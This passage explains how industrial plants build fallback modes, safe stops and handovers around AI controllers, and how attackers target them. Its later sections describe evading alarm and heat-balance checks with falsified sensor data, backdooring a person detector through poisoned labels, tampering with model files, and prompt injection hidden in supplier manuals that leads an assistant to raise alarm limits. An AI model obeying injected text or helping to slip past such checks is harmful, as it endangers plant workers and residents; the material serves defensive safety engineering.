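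When a vehicle has more than one fault, its speed limit needs to be calculated for that combination. With both a short detection range and weak brakes, the correct limit is about 0.45 m/s. The lower of the two limits in the table, 0.6 m/s, is too fast because weak brakes use up more of the 2 m detection range. Five capabilities that can each be lost or intact give 32 combinations, so designers usually group the combinations and give each group the lowest limit among them.

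Researchers on road vehicles disagree about when to apply such limits. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), Colwell and colleagues shrink the operating envelope after a fault, so that a damaged vehicle can still finish its trip under easier conditions. The paper instead limits the vehicle from the start to conditions it could handle in its degraded mode. In a factory, the first approach would keep a vehicle off the ramp once its brakes were weak, while the second would keep all vehicles off any ramp where they couldn't stop with weak brakes. The second approach is safer but rules out more routes. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) adds that a vehicle that only has to reach a safe stopping place may need different remaining capabilities from one that has to keep working.

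### Triggers and return

*JW-ASTClaw* (2026), a control system for a remote solar telescope, has four levels. Normally, a large language model on a distant server helps run the observations. If the network fails, the system only summarises data, and a smaller local model is meant to take over the decisions, although the team has not yet benchmarked it at the station. The third level is the telescope's old rule-based control, and the fourth is manual observation. The system leaves the top level after three consecutive failed calls, each with a five-second timeout, and returns to it after one successful call.

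Such an easy return can make the system switch back and forth. If half of all calls failed at random, it would on average drop to the lower level after 14 calls and return after two more. This switching does little harm at a telescope, but people in an aisle would find it hard to predict a vehicle that kept changing speed. The trigger also tests only whether the model answers, so a model that answers promptly but wrongly stays in control. The designers claim that the system can never become less capable than the old automation, but this is true only if something else catches wrong answers.

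According to *Physical AI* (2026), a machine should return to normal operation only when there is evidence that the cause of the problem has gone. For dust, a minute of clear images may be enough, while weak brakes need repair. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, because repeated attempts can add wear, delay and unwanted contact. Suppose a restart fixes nine out of ten ordinary crashes of the person detector. Three restarts in a row would then fail for only about one in a thousand ordinary crashes, so if that happens, the cause is probably something else and a technician should look at it.

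Some modes should have no automatic return. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a nuclear inspection robot patrols at full speed until the radiation dose passes a first threshold, then slows down and raises an alert. Above a second threshold, it halts and waits for staff to retrieve it. The paper specifies the mode changes as formal properties of the robot's model, including the rule that the robot can't leave the last mode by itself. These properties don't establish that halting is wise, since a robot that stops in strong radiation keeps absorbing it, and someone may have to go in to retrieve the robot.

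### When stopping is dangerous

In the reactor, shutting the feed does not stop the heat. If all the unreacted feed in the vessel reacts and nothing removes the heat, the temperature rises by

ΔT = m·q / (M·c),

where m is the mass of unreacted feed, q the heat released per kilogram of feed, M the mass of the contents and c their heat capacity. With 100 kg of unreacted feed at 1,000 kJ/kg, and 2,000 kg of contents at 2.5 kJ/kg per °C, the rise is 20 °C. A reactor at 90 °C would reach 110 °C, well above the trip limit of 100 °C used earlier. A degraded mode therefore has to keep the coolant and the stirrer running after the feed has stopped, and both need backup power.

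Stopping or losing power can also make a robot dangerous. An arm that stops halfway through a lift may leave a heavy load hanging over a walkway, and a vacuum gripper drops its load when it loses power. *Physical AI* recommends that the robot first secure the object, release stored energy or reach a stable position. The safe state therefore changes during a task.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that plants approve such exit states beforehand and test them by withdrawing the robot's authorisation at random moments. If the load isn't securely supported for half a second of a ten-second cycle, a random test has a 5% chance of falling within that half-second. A plant would need 59 random tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, so it makes sense to time some tests to fall within such periods.

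### Robots that fall without power

A walking humanoid robot falls over if its power is cut, whereas conventional machine safety assumes that cutting the power makes a machine safe. The robot's safe state is standing still, which requires working motors, sensors and balance software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap.

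A team at Siemens built a work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out which parts of its emergency stop they could assess with existing methods. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety-rated controller sent the stop command over a wireless link. The team compared this setup with a standard Siemens emergency stop, which has a calculated total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The last element of the standard stop is a pair of switches that cut the power. In the humanoid, the last element is the balance software, and nobody has established a failure rate for it. The onboard computer that receives the stop command isn't safety-rated.

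Ding and colleagues then interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, and ran three trials of each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a robot that fell in 22% of such stops would still have a 5% chance of staying upright in all 12.

Stopping time also determines where the light curtain has to be placed. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time at about 1.1 seconds. At the walking speed of 1.6 m/s used in the standard on protective distances, a person would cover about 1.8 m in that time, more than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 m cell. The robot may also be walking towards the person. It can't always stop faster, because if one foot is in the air it has to put it down first, and braking too hard can topple it.

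If the robot can't stop upright, a controlled fall may be better. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping controller for the same type of robot, together with two networks that assess whether a stop can still succeed. One estimates the probability of success, and the other calculates a danger value from the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stay upright only if both networks have indicated for five control steps in a row that it can. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, which makes its fall less violent.

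In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 stops from postures and movements not used in training. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s but fell between 2 and 3 m/s. On the physical robot, 28 of 30 attempts with the hardest of five motions ended in failure, although the team inferred these failures from the networks' own estimates because it had not recorded the robot's posture.

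The decision rule has a low error rate, but it makes the robot fall more often. In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, a robot that always tried to stay upright would have failed 797 times. The two networks wrongly approved only 31 of those attempts, but they also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. Falls would therefore rise from 797 to 2,288, nearly all of them damped. The rule is worthwhile only if a damped fall does less than about a third of the harm of a failed stop, and Long and colleagues describe their damping mode as deliberately simple.

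*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) emphasizes prevention. The robot should always remain in a state from which its stopping controller can still stop it safely, the same idea as the recoverable region in the Simplex architecture. In a factory, this would mostly mean walking slowly, which lowers productivity somewhat but reduces how often the robot has to choose between two kinds of fall.

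No dedicated safety standard for these robots exists yet. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance, however many legs or wheels they have. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment. It excludes remotely steered robots, use outside industrial settings, and dangerous loads such as molten metal. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into workplaces. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish in about May 2028, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part.

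The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) is a roadmap for such work. According to Prather's summary in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, the group wants new test methods for stability and for how robots fall. Until these exist, buyers have no common scale for comparing humanoids, and a result such as 96.4% depends heavily on which movements the tester chose.

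### Returning to conventional control

A process plant usually has an obvious fallback, the conventional controller that ran the process before the AI arrived. The switch itself can cause trouble, however. A simple controller for the reactor might set the coolant flow as

u = K·e + I,

where e is how far the temperature lies above the set point, K is a constant, and I gradually adds up past errors. Suppose the AI deliberately keeps the reactor 1 °C above this set point for an hour to improve the yield. The idle controller treats that as an error it has failed to correct. If I grows by 0.01 kg/s every second, it reaches 36 kg/s, and at the switch the coolant valve opens as far as it can. This chills the reactor, and unreacted feed builds up.

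Engineers prevent this with smooth transfer. While the AI is in control, the software keeps setting I to u_AI − K·e, where u_AI is the AI's current command. If that command is 2.0 kg/s, K is 0.3 and e is 1 °C, then I is 1.7 kg/s. When the conventional controller takes over, it starts at 2.0 kg/s and moves gradually from there.

Smooth transfer is the wrong choice if the AI's last command caused the problem. Suppose the AI has cut the coolant flow to 0.5 kg/s when the reactor needs 2.0 kg/s, and the temperature is 5 °C too high. The conventional controller would start at 0.5 kg/s and raise the flow by only 0.05 kg/s each second, so it would take about 30 seconds to reach 2.0 kg/s. A plant therefore needs a smooth switch for planned handovers and an abrupt one for emergencies, and the trigger has to select between them.

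Google's data-centre cooling is a well-known early example of such a fallback. In 2016, its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for operators to apply. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a later version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and chose those that would use the least energy within the safety limits. The system discarded actions with uncertain predictions and checked the rest against the operators' limits. The local control system then checked them again.

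If the AI broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also switch back from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30% after a few months. DeepMind later worked with the building-equipment company Trane on two other sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported savings of about 9% and 13% there.

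Cooling suits this design because temperatures change slowly and the old rules already kept the equipment safe. An occasional wrong decision wastes some energy, and the system makes a new decision five minutes later. Switching back to the old rules from time to time also gave up little of the savings, so operators had little reason to keep using an AI they distrusted.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes more detailed rules for AI that manages computing infrastructure. If a slowly changing reading is missing, the system uses a forecast with a wider margin. For a safety-critical reading, it assumes a conservative value, and if no safe substitute exists, it stops optimising. When the simulation that normally checks the AI's actions is unavailable, the AI may not raise power use, move workloads or change network routes. If several AI agents lose contact with their coordinator, each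 keeps the last settings that worked for all of them. The last rule is the weakest for cooling, because settings that were right on a cool morning may not cool enough by the afternoon.

### Contracts that select the mode

A table of modes works for one vehicle from one manufacturer but becomes unmanageable when machines from different companies work together in changing combinations. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, give the example of farm machinery that takes control of the tractor pulling it, including its speed and steering. Tractors, implements and satellite receivers can be combined in too many ways to analyse beforehand.

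One solution is the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert. Safety experts issue it during development, after checking the safety argument by hand. It states what a component guarantees, what it requires from other components to do so, and what runtime evidence it needs. Runtime evidence can be any check with a yes-or-no result, such as whether the outdoor temperature is within limits.

For the vehicle, the certificate could contain three guarantees:

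- Safe at 2 m/s, if the detector guarantees a range of 6.6 m and the vehicle passed this morning's brake test.
- Safe at 0.6 m/s, if the detector guarantees a range of 2 m and the vehicle passed the same test.
- Safe at standstill, with no demands.

The vehicle uses the fastest mode whose conditions all hold. When dust shortens the detection range, the detector withdraws its first guarantee and the vehicle slows down, without needing any information about the dust. If a new factory has ceiling cameras that guarantee that an aisle is empty, the vehicle can use that guarantee in place of its own detector's.

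Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering Lifecycle with ConSerts* describes how to use the certificates in a factory. When machines come together, software first checks whether their certificates are compatible. Monitors then collect the evidence and guarantees during operation. Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos developed a tool that generates such monitors automatically and tried it on a robot-assisted manufacturing task.

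A guarantee that arrives by radio also needs an expiry time, or the vehicle would keep relying on the ceiling cameras after the link failed. If guarantees last half a second, a person and the vehicle can get 1.8 m closer before the vehicle detects the failure, so the safety distance has to include that 1.8 m.

The scheme still depends on each component detecting its own errors. A detector that mistakes a kneeling fitter for a box still guarantees its full range, and every component that relies on that guarantee inherits the mistake. Schneider and colleagues also wrote that ConSerts were not yet mature. The scheme is most convincing for conditions that engineers can measure directly, such as braking strength or the age of a message.

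### Handing over to a person

Many plans end with a person taking control, and the time this takes varies widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A design based on the average would fail the slowest drivers. Even at 0.6 m/s, the factory vehicle would travel about 15 m in 25.7 seconds, so it should stop before handing over. The reactor's operator needs ten minutes to handle an alarm, so the degraded mode has to keep the process safe without help for at least that long.

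The person may also not respond, so a request for help is never a safe state by itself. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) covers this case by requiring a robot with degraded performance to remain in a safe state and alert the operator after a failed handover.

People who take over from the AI may be out of practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 airline pilots. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well by hand, even those who rarely did so. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising an instrument failure. Similarly, plant operators would probably remember how to turn a valve by hand but have trouble knowing when to turn it if they had not been following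 the process.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% of the time after it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

People can rely too much on automation even without a long loss of practice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students, rather than trained operators, a simulated flying task with or without an automated aid. The instruments showed both groups the same information. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

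Drills are the main remedy, since real handovers are too rare to keep operators in practice. If the AI fails once every two years and a plant has five shift crews, each crew takes over for real about once in ten years. Running the process without AI for one shift a month would give every crew about two practice shifts a year and would also test whether the conventional controller still works.

### How much function remains?

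Bychkov proposes measures for comparing fallback designs. Degradation depth is the difference between normal quality and the lowest quality after a fault. Functional availability is the share of time that quality stays above a stated minimum. Efficiency is the average quality over time, as a share of normal quality.

In an eight-hour shift, the vehicle might drive normally for seven hours, slow to 0.6 m/s for 50 minutes because of dust, and stand still for the last ten minutes. Its efficiency, measured by speed, is then 91%. It would have been 87.5% if the vehicle had stopped for the whole hour, so the slow mode adds little by this measure. Functional availability depends on the minimum speed chosen. It is 98% with a minimum of 0.5 m/s, but 87.5% with a minimum of 1 m/s, the same as if the vehicle had stopped for the whole hour. The company therefore has to set the minimum according to what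 the factory needs before it compares designs. Degradation depth is the same in every case, because the vehicle stood still at some point.

Bychkov applied the measures to a drone swarm and an AI service with a cloud backup, but only by calculation. Published experiments with injected failures mostly report narrower results. In the Siemens trials, the robot kept its balance every time but stopped doing its task entirely, and Ding and colleagues left availability for a later study. The sensor-fault benchmark described earlier comes closer to measuring how much performance remains after a fault. Under the worst fault for each model, the GRU forecaster's error on wind turbine data grew by only 6%, while Chronos-2's error on traffic data nearly doubled.

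### The cost of needless stops

Stopping a machine whenever its AI's output is in doubt can make a plant less safe and also waste working time. Suppose a vehicle stops needlessly six times an hour and stands still for two minutes each time, until a worker walks over and releases it. It would lose 20% of its working time. If it slowed down for ten seconds each time instead, it would lose less than 2%.

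Workers who lose a fifth of their output to false stops have a strong reason to switch the safeguard off. A 2006 report by the German accident insurers' federation HVBG, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, estimated that people had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or at times. These were mostly guards and switches rather than AI monitors, but the motive for bypassing them is the same.

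Bypassing quickly outweighs the quality of the safeguard. If a protective stop fails once in 100 demands and somebody bypasses it 5% of the time, it fails on average in

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06,

or six demands in 100. A less sensitive stop that failed twice in 100 demands, but annoyed nobody enough to bypass it, would be three times as reliable. The plant's safety calculation would still show the more sensitive stop as the better one. Plants should therefore log every bypass and treat frequent ones as a design fault. An attacker who can trigger needless stops could exploit the same impatience.

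Designing for the actual situation instead of the worst case also reduces needless stops. Fraunhofer IESE worked with Hitachi on mobile logistics robots whose monitors assess the current risk and the robot's remaining abilities. Conventional safeguards are designed for the worst case of both, so they slow the robot more often than necessary. The project summary reports a gain in efficiency but gives no figures.

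Degraded modes create problems too. Six modes have up to 30 possible transitions between them, and engineers have to check each one. A mode that works tolerably well can also become permanent. If a vehicle can deliver pallets at 0.6 m/s with a dirty lens, workers on a busy shift may never clean the lens, and the vehicle is then less able to cope when the next part fails. A time limit prevents this: the vehicle might run in slow mode for one shift, then finish its delivery, park and stay there until somebody has cleaned the lens.

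## What happens when someone attacks the AI or its safeguards?

The calculations so far assume that faults occur at random, independently of what the rest of the plant is doing, but an attacker can choose when to cause one. If technicians bypass the reactor's trip for eight hours a year to test it, a random loss of cooling has about a 0.1% chance of happening during those hours. If an attacker who has read the maintenance schedule causes the loss of cooling, the chance is close to 100%.

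An attacker can also defeat several layers at once. The earlier figure of one runaway in 10,000 years no longer holds if one stolen login gives access to the AI controller, the operator's alarm and the trip. Fleets have the same problem, because a manipulated update could disable perception in every vehicle in one night.

Nobody can reliably estimate how often such attacks will happen, so it is more useful to assume that one succeeds and ask what still works afterwards. If an attacker controls the reactor's AI but cannot reach or observe the trip, the trip's single valve assembly still fails with its usual probability of 0.0092, and about one attack in 109 causes a runaway. If the attacker can also switch the trip off, every attack causes a runaway.

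### Triton

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex, do the same job as the reactor's trip. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the malware, now known as Triton, was meant to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. The department charged a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute, and the charges remain allegations.

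The malware instead caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the refinery down twice. The first shutdown came in June, and staff blamed a mechanical glitch, according to an article that InfoSec News reposted. The intruders then returned with a version made for the refinery's exact controller model, which spread to other safety controllers within hours, as Dark Reading reports. When the plant shut down again on 4 August, the engineers on the weekend shift did not know why, according to Threatpost. The owners called in investigators, who found the malware.

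The refinery shut down because a check of the controllers' program code failed, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). Shutting down after a failed check is ordinary fail-safe design, but it worked here only because the malware contained a mistake. Without the mistake, the refinery might have run for months with no working protection, and nobody would have noticed until the protection was next needed.

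Triton showed that separating the safety controller isn't enough if an attacker can still reach it over a network. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) warned that access to the safety network could be enough to install and run malicious code. A Schneider Electric director said in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* that Triton used no inherent vulnerability in the product, so better software might not have helped much. Wypior's *TRITON’s Tactics and Techniques in the ICS domain* explains that the malware could reprogram controllers that were in "Program" mode. Engineers need that mode only while they are changing the program.

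After the first shutdown, staff treated the attack as a random hardware failure and restarted the plant with the intruders still in its network. Two months later, the plant shut down again. Plants should therefore treat an unexplained trip of a safety controller as a possible attack until they find the cause.

### Attacks on industrial controllers in 2025 and 2026

The Triton attack did not involve AI. Attackers sometimes used AI as a tool in the best-documented recent attacks, but none of these attacks is known to have targeted an AI system.

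| Attack | Effect | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Grid operators lost remote control, generation continued | None reported |
| Polish manufacturer, same day | Data-destroying software on the company's computers | Tool: a language model probably wrote much of the software |
| US industrial controllers, from March 2026 | Attackers disabled shutdown and alarm logic and falsified displays | None reported |
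| US water utilities, July 2026 | Lockouts, pressure loss, flooding | None reported |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Mainly reconnaissance and testing | Tool: AI-generated scripts |

The Polish attacks took place during severe cold on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes damage at 30 or more wind and solar farms. The farms kept producing electricity, but at two sites the attackers also disabled protection relays, the devices that detect and isolate electrical faults. Continued production is therefore a poor measure of how safe a site is after an attack.

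Security software blocked a similar attack at a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers. At a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, the attackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment. The Hacker News (2026) reports that recovery began while the intruders were still active, and that no customer lost heat or power. In July 2026, the main attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Record, but CERT Polska did not name a culprit in the attack on the smaller plant.

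CERT Polska suspects that the attackers used a language model to write the software used against the manufacturer, partly because the code that overwrites files contains nonsensical comments. That would make it an early and rather clumsy example of attackers using AI as a tool. The code's method looked faster than overwriting whole files but was much slower in practice.

Eight months later, the NSA and other American agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that AI was greatly reducing the skill and time needed to write working attack tools. The targets included Siemens's safety controllers, the same class of device that Triton attacked. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, the activity was mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed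 destruction.

The attacks most worrying for functional safety required no AI. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers left the logic running one victim's equipment in place but added new logic that overrode the controller's safe operating limits. Elsewhere, attackers disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without operators being warned. Triton allegedly had much the same purpose, but these attackers reached ordinary controllers directly over the internet. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research on one Iran-linked group, which in 2023 was still displaying slogans on operators' screens.

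In July 2026, attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers at American water utilities. The attacks affected more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota, and utilities in at least seven states reported incidents. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water and run equipment by hand for long periods. A plant whose operators had forgotten how to run it by hand would have been much worse off.

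### False sensor data

Attackers can mislead an AI controller by falsifying its inputs, without touching the model. In Blakely's tests, described earlier, no detector flagged old readings replayed in place of new ones.

One defence against replay is to make a small change that the attacker does not expect. If the plant raises the reactor's coolant flow by 2%, the water warms by about 11.8 °C on its way through the jacket instead of 12 °C, and an old recording won't contain this dip. With a random error of 0.5 °C per reading, roughly 40 independent readings are enough to detect it. The method fails if the attacker can see the flow command and calculate the matching temperature.

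Attackers can also stay just inside an alarm limit. The reactor's input guard raises an alarm when two thermometers differ by more than 2.1 °C. A drifting thermometer eventually triggers it, but an attacker who can read one thermometer and falsify the other can hold the difference at 2 °C indefinitely. The AI then runs the reactor up to 2 °C too hot, which is tolerable because the trip limit is 10 °C away. If the attacker falsifies both thermometers, the guard no longer limits how far the AI can overheat the reactor.

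A physical plausibility check makes this harder, because the attacker has to keep every related reading consistent. Suppose the plant compares the heat that the reaction produces with the heat that the coolant removes, and allows a difference of 5 kW for measurement error. An attacker who keeps the difference just below 5 kW can add

5 kW × 3,600 s = 18,000 kJ per hour.

This warms the reactor's 2,000 kg of contents by 3.6 °C an hour, so they reach the trip limit in under three hours while the display shows a steady temperature.

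Averaging over time reduces what an attacker can hide. If the measurement errors are random and independent from minute to minute, averaging 60 readings allows a limit about eight times tighter, or 0.65 kW. The same attack would then take more than 21 hours. Constant calibration errors don't average out, so the real gain is smaller. In either case, the trip's own thermometer still shows the true temperature as long as the attacker can't reach it.

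Camera images have no heat balance, so developers may use adversarial training for the vehicle's person detector. For each training image x with the correct label y, the software searches for the small change δ that harms the model most. The model then learns from the altered image. In mathematical terms, training minimises the average of

max loss(x + δ, y), over all changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Adversarial training makes the model less sensitive to changes up to the size ε, but a large printed pattern on a jacket may lie far outside that range. The training can therefore reduce the number of successful attacks, but it can't support a claim that none will succeed. It is also slower, because if the search for changes that fool the model takes ten steps per image, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation.

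### Poisoned data and altered models

Someone who can change the training data can build a fault into the model before it reaches the plant. A few relabelled images might train the person detector to classify anyone wearing a certain logo as a pallet. The detector would still pass a test of 3,000 encounters in which nobody wore that logo. Its measured failure rate would be correct for ordinary use but would not predict how it behaves when someone wears the logo.

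Checking a random sample of labels catches large changes. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, a review of 600 images has a 95% probability of finding at least one. If only 0.05% are wrong, the same probability requires about 6,000 images. An attacker needs few images if the trigger is distinctive, so it is better to control who can change the data and record every change than to rely on sampling. CISA also recommends that plants know where their training data is and how suppliers access it.

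After training, an attacker might alter the model file itself and choose the weights so that the model fails only in certain situations.

Digital signatures protect the model file against tampering. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the file, the vehicle recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and the attacker cannot sign the new fingerprint without the secret key.

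The Polish attacks show the risk of relying on signature checks. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto controllers at most of the wind and solar farms. Newer versions of those controllers could check signatures, but CERT Polska found that nobody had turned the feature on. The feature also had a flaw that would have let attackers bypass it.

A signature proves only where a file came from. If the training data was poisoned, the developer unknowingly signs a poisoned model. Attackers may also get into the supplier's systems. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Russian officers did this between 2012 and 2014 and hid malware in legitimate updates for industrial control software. A plant therefore needs its own acceptance tests even for a correctly signed model.

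### Instructions hidden in text

Language models can also be attacked through the text they process, a method called prompt injection. An assistant that helps operators may read maintenance notes, supplier manuals and emails. The model receives this text in the same form as its instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. A sentence hidden in a supplier's manual could therefore lead the assistant to recommend a higher alarm limit.

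The damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If it can only make suggestions, an operator still has a chance to notice wrong advice. If it has permission to change alarm limits, it could apply a wrong limit at once. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, an executive at the security company Xona Systems recommends keeping AI tools away from direct control of production equipment and having a person approve every change they propose.

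Operators' approval is a weak safeguard if they have learned to trust the assistant. In the flying experiment described earlier, students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to point out than students without one. A fixed rule outside the language model is more dependable. If the alarm system rejects any limit above 90 °C, the assistant cannot set a higher one, whatever text it has read.

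These attacks on models may matter less at present than the network connections that AI adds. Attackers got into the American controllers because the controllers were reachable from the internet. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that needs an internet connection, and CISA advises buyers to ask whether the AI can run without one and whether they can turn the AI off. A plant could choose a well-protected model and still give attackers a way in through the supplier's remote service.

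### Network zones and the independent trip

IEC 62443, the main series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones joined by controlled connections called conduits. Equipment in a zone may communicate outside it only in ways the plant's operator has explicitly allowed. For the reactor, the trip could be in one zone, the AI and conventional controllers in another, and the business computers in a third.

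Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering that plants following the standards should face little risk from embedded AI, because a zone blocks unapproved outside communication. This is a good argument about data leaks and remote access, but it doesn't cover a false reading from a sensor inside the zone or a poisoned model that staff install through an approved connection.

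Attackers can also get past the barriers between zones, so dividing a network protects a plant only if no single login opens every zone. Many of the Polish farms had divided their networks, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that kept the parts separate and could give themselves access to everything behind it.

A one-way gateway is harder to defeat because its hardware can send data in only one direction. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend such gateways for exporting plant records where appropriate. A maintenance model can work on exported records without a path back into the plant. The hydrogen forecast described earlier could work the same way, since its operators only need a display. The reactor's AI controller can't, because it has to send commands to the coolant valve. It has to run inside the control zone, and every new version of the model has to come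 in from outside.

Some effective protections are simple. The FBI and its partners advise owners of Rockwell controllers to turn the physical mode switch to the "run" position. A remote attacker can't move this switch. It protects a plant only if engineers return it to "run" after each change, so an open panel or a switch left in the wrong position should raise an alarm.

The last layer is a trip that the attacker can't reach, with at most a one-way connection that sends out its status. Where the hazard is pressure, a spring-loaded relief valve is even harder to attack because it contains no software. The plant should also hand control from the AI to the conventional controller before technicians bypass the trip for a test. Otherwise, anyone who sees the maintenance schedule can tell when an attack on the AI would be most dangerous.

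### When safety and security conflict

Industrial equipment is normally designed to stop when it cannot confirm that continuing is safe. An attacker can exploit this by causing such uncertainty, for instance by jamming the radio link to a vehicle. The resulting stop prevents a collision but also halts production, and frequent stops tempt workers to bypass the safeguard. In some plants, stopping is harmful. Shutting down a heating plant protects the turbine but can leave residents without heat in severe cold.

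The designer can let anyone stop the vehicle but allow only an authorised person to restart it or raise its speed limit. Making stops harder to trigger is usually the wrong answer. If stop commands needed a valid password, for example, a corrupted message or an expired key could prevent a real emergency stop. A degraded mode could also let a vehicle that loses its radio link continue slowly on its own sensors, so jamming would slow it down rather than stop it for the whole shift.

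Logins cause a similar conflict. Twenty seconds spent on a password make little difference in a reactor that warms by 1 °C a minute. Failing to log in at all is more serious. If operators normally fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, and a forgotten password or locked account stops another 5% of those who would have responded correctly, the overall failure probability is

1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145.

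Runaways become 45% more frequent, even though nobody has changed the alarm or the trip. The water utilities had a more extreme version of this problem when attackers changed the passwords and locked operators out. An emergency stop button should therefore work without a login, though it can be behind a locked control-room door if necessary. Changing a trip limit is never urgent, so it can require two people and a password.

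Patches are the hardest case. The NSA and its partners tell owners to apply critical patches as soon as possible, but also to test all updates before installing them. Both are sensible, but testing can take weeks. Restarting a controller mid-process can itself interrupt service, as the head of one security company points out in SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns*. Another executive quoted there concludes from the Minnesota attacks that defenders may have only hours.

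A plant can gain time with measures that leave the safety software unchanged. It can disconnect the affected controller from outside networks, turn its mode switch to "run" and check that its program matches a trusted copy. It can then test the patch and install it at the next planned stop. If the patch changes a learned model, the company also has to work out which earlier test results still apply.

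### Analysing both risks together

These conflicts often get worse when separate teams handle safety and security. A security team may add a login without realizing that it delays an emergency action, or a safety team may add a wireless stop that gives attackers a path into the control zone. In a joint risk analysis, the teams start from the hazards safety engineers have already listed. For each hazard, they ask what an attacker with a given kind of access could change and what would still prevent harm.

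For a runaway in the reactor, part of the result might look like this:

| Attacker controls | Worst effect | Remaining protection | Additional measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors that the AI uses | Slow overheating | Trip with its own sensor | Hourly heat balance |
| AI controller | Coolant cut at a bad moment | Backup controller and trip | No AI control during trip tests |
| Engineering computer for both controllers and trip | Coolant cut and trip disabled | Relief valve, if sized for a runaway | Separate computer for the trip, mode switch in "run" |

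The last row resembles Triton, and an ordinary safety calculation would have missed it because every device in it is reliable. The table shows where a single access defeats every safeguard, and the plant should fix those weaknesses first. This doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is. The safety engineers then check whether each additional measure could delay or block a protective action, and the security engineers check whether it creates a new way in.

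Standards for AI are only starting to cover attacks on AI systems and their safeguards. BSI, the British standards body, says the planned ISO/IEC volume of worked examples will include "general considerations" on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Plant operators will probably have to work out the details themselves for some time.

### Keeping the threat model current

A threat model records what attackers might want, what they can reach and what they can do. Failure rates for valves change slowly, but a threat model can become outdated within weeks. The FBI and its partners first published their warning on 7 April 2026, about Rockwell controllers, and extended it to Schneider Electric and Siemens on 22 July. A plant with Siemens equipment that had dismissed the April version as irrelevant would have been wrong by then, and the Minnesota attacks began four days after the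 update.

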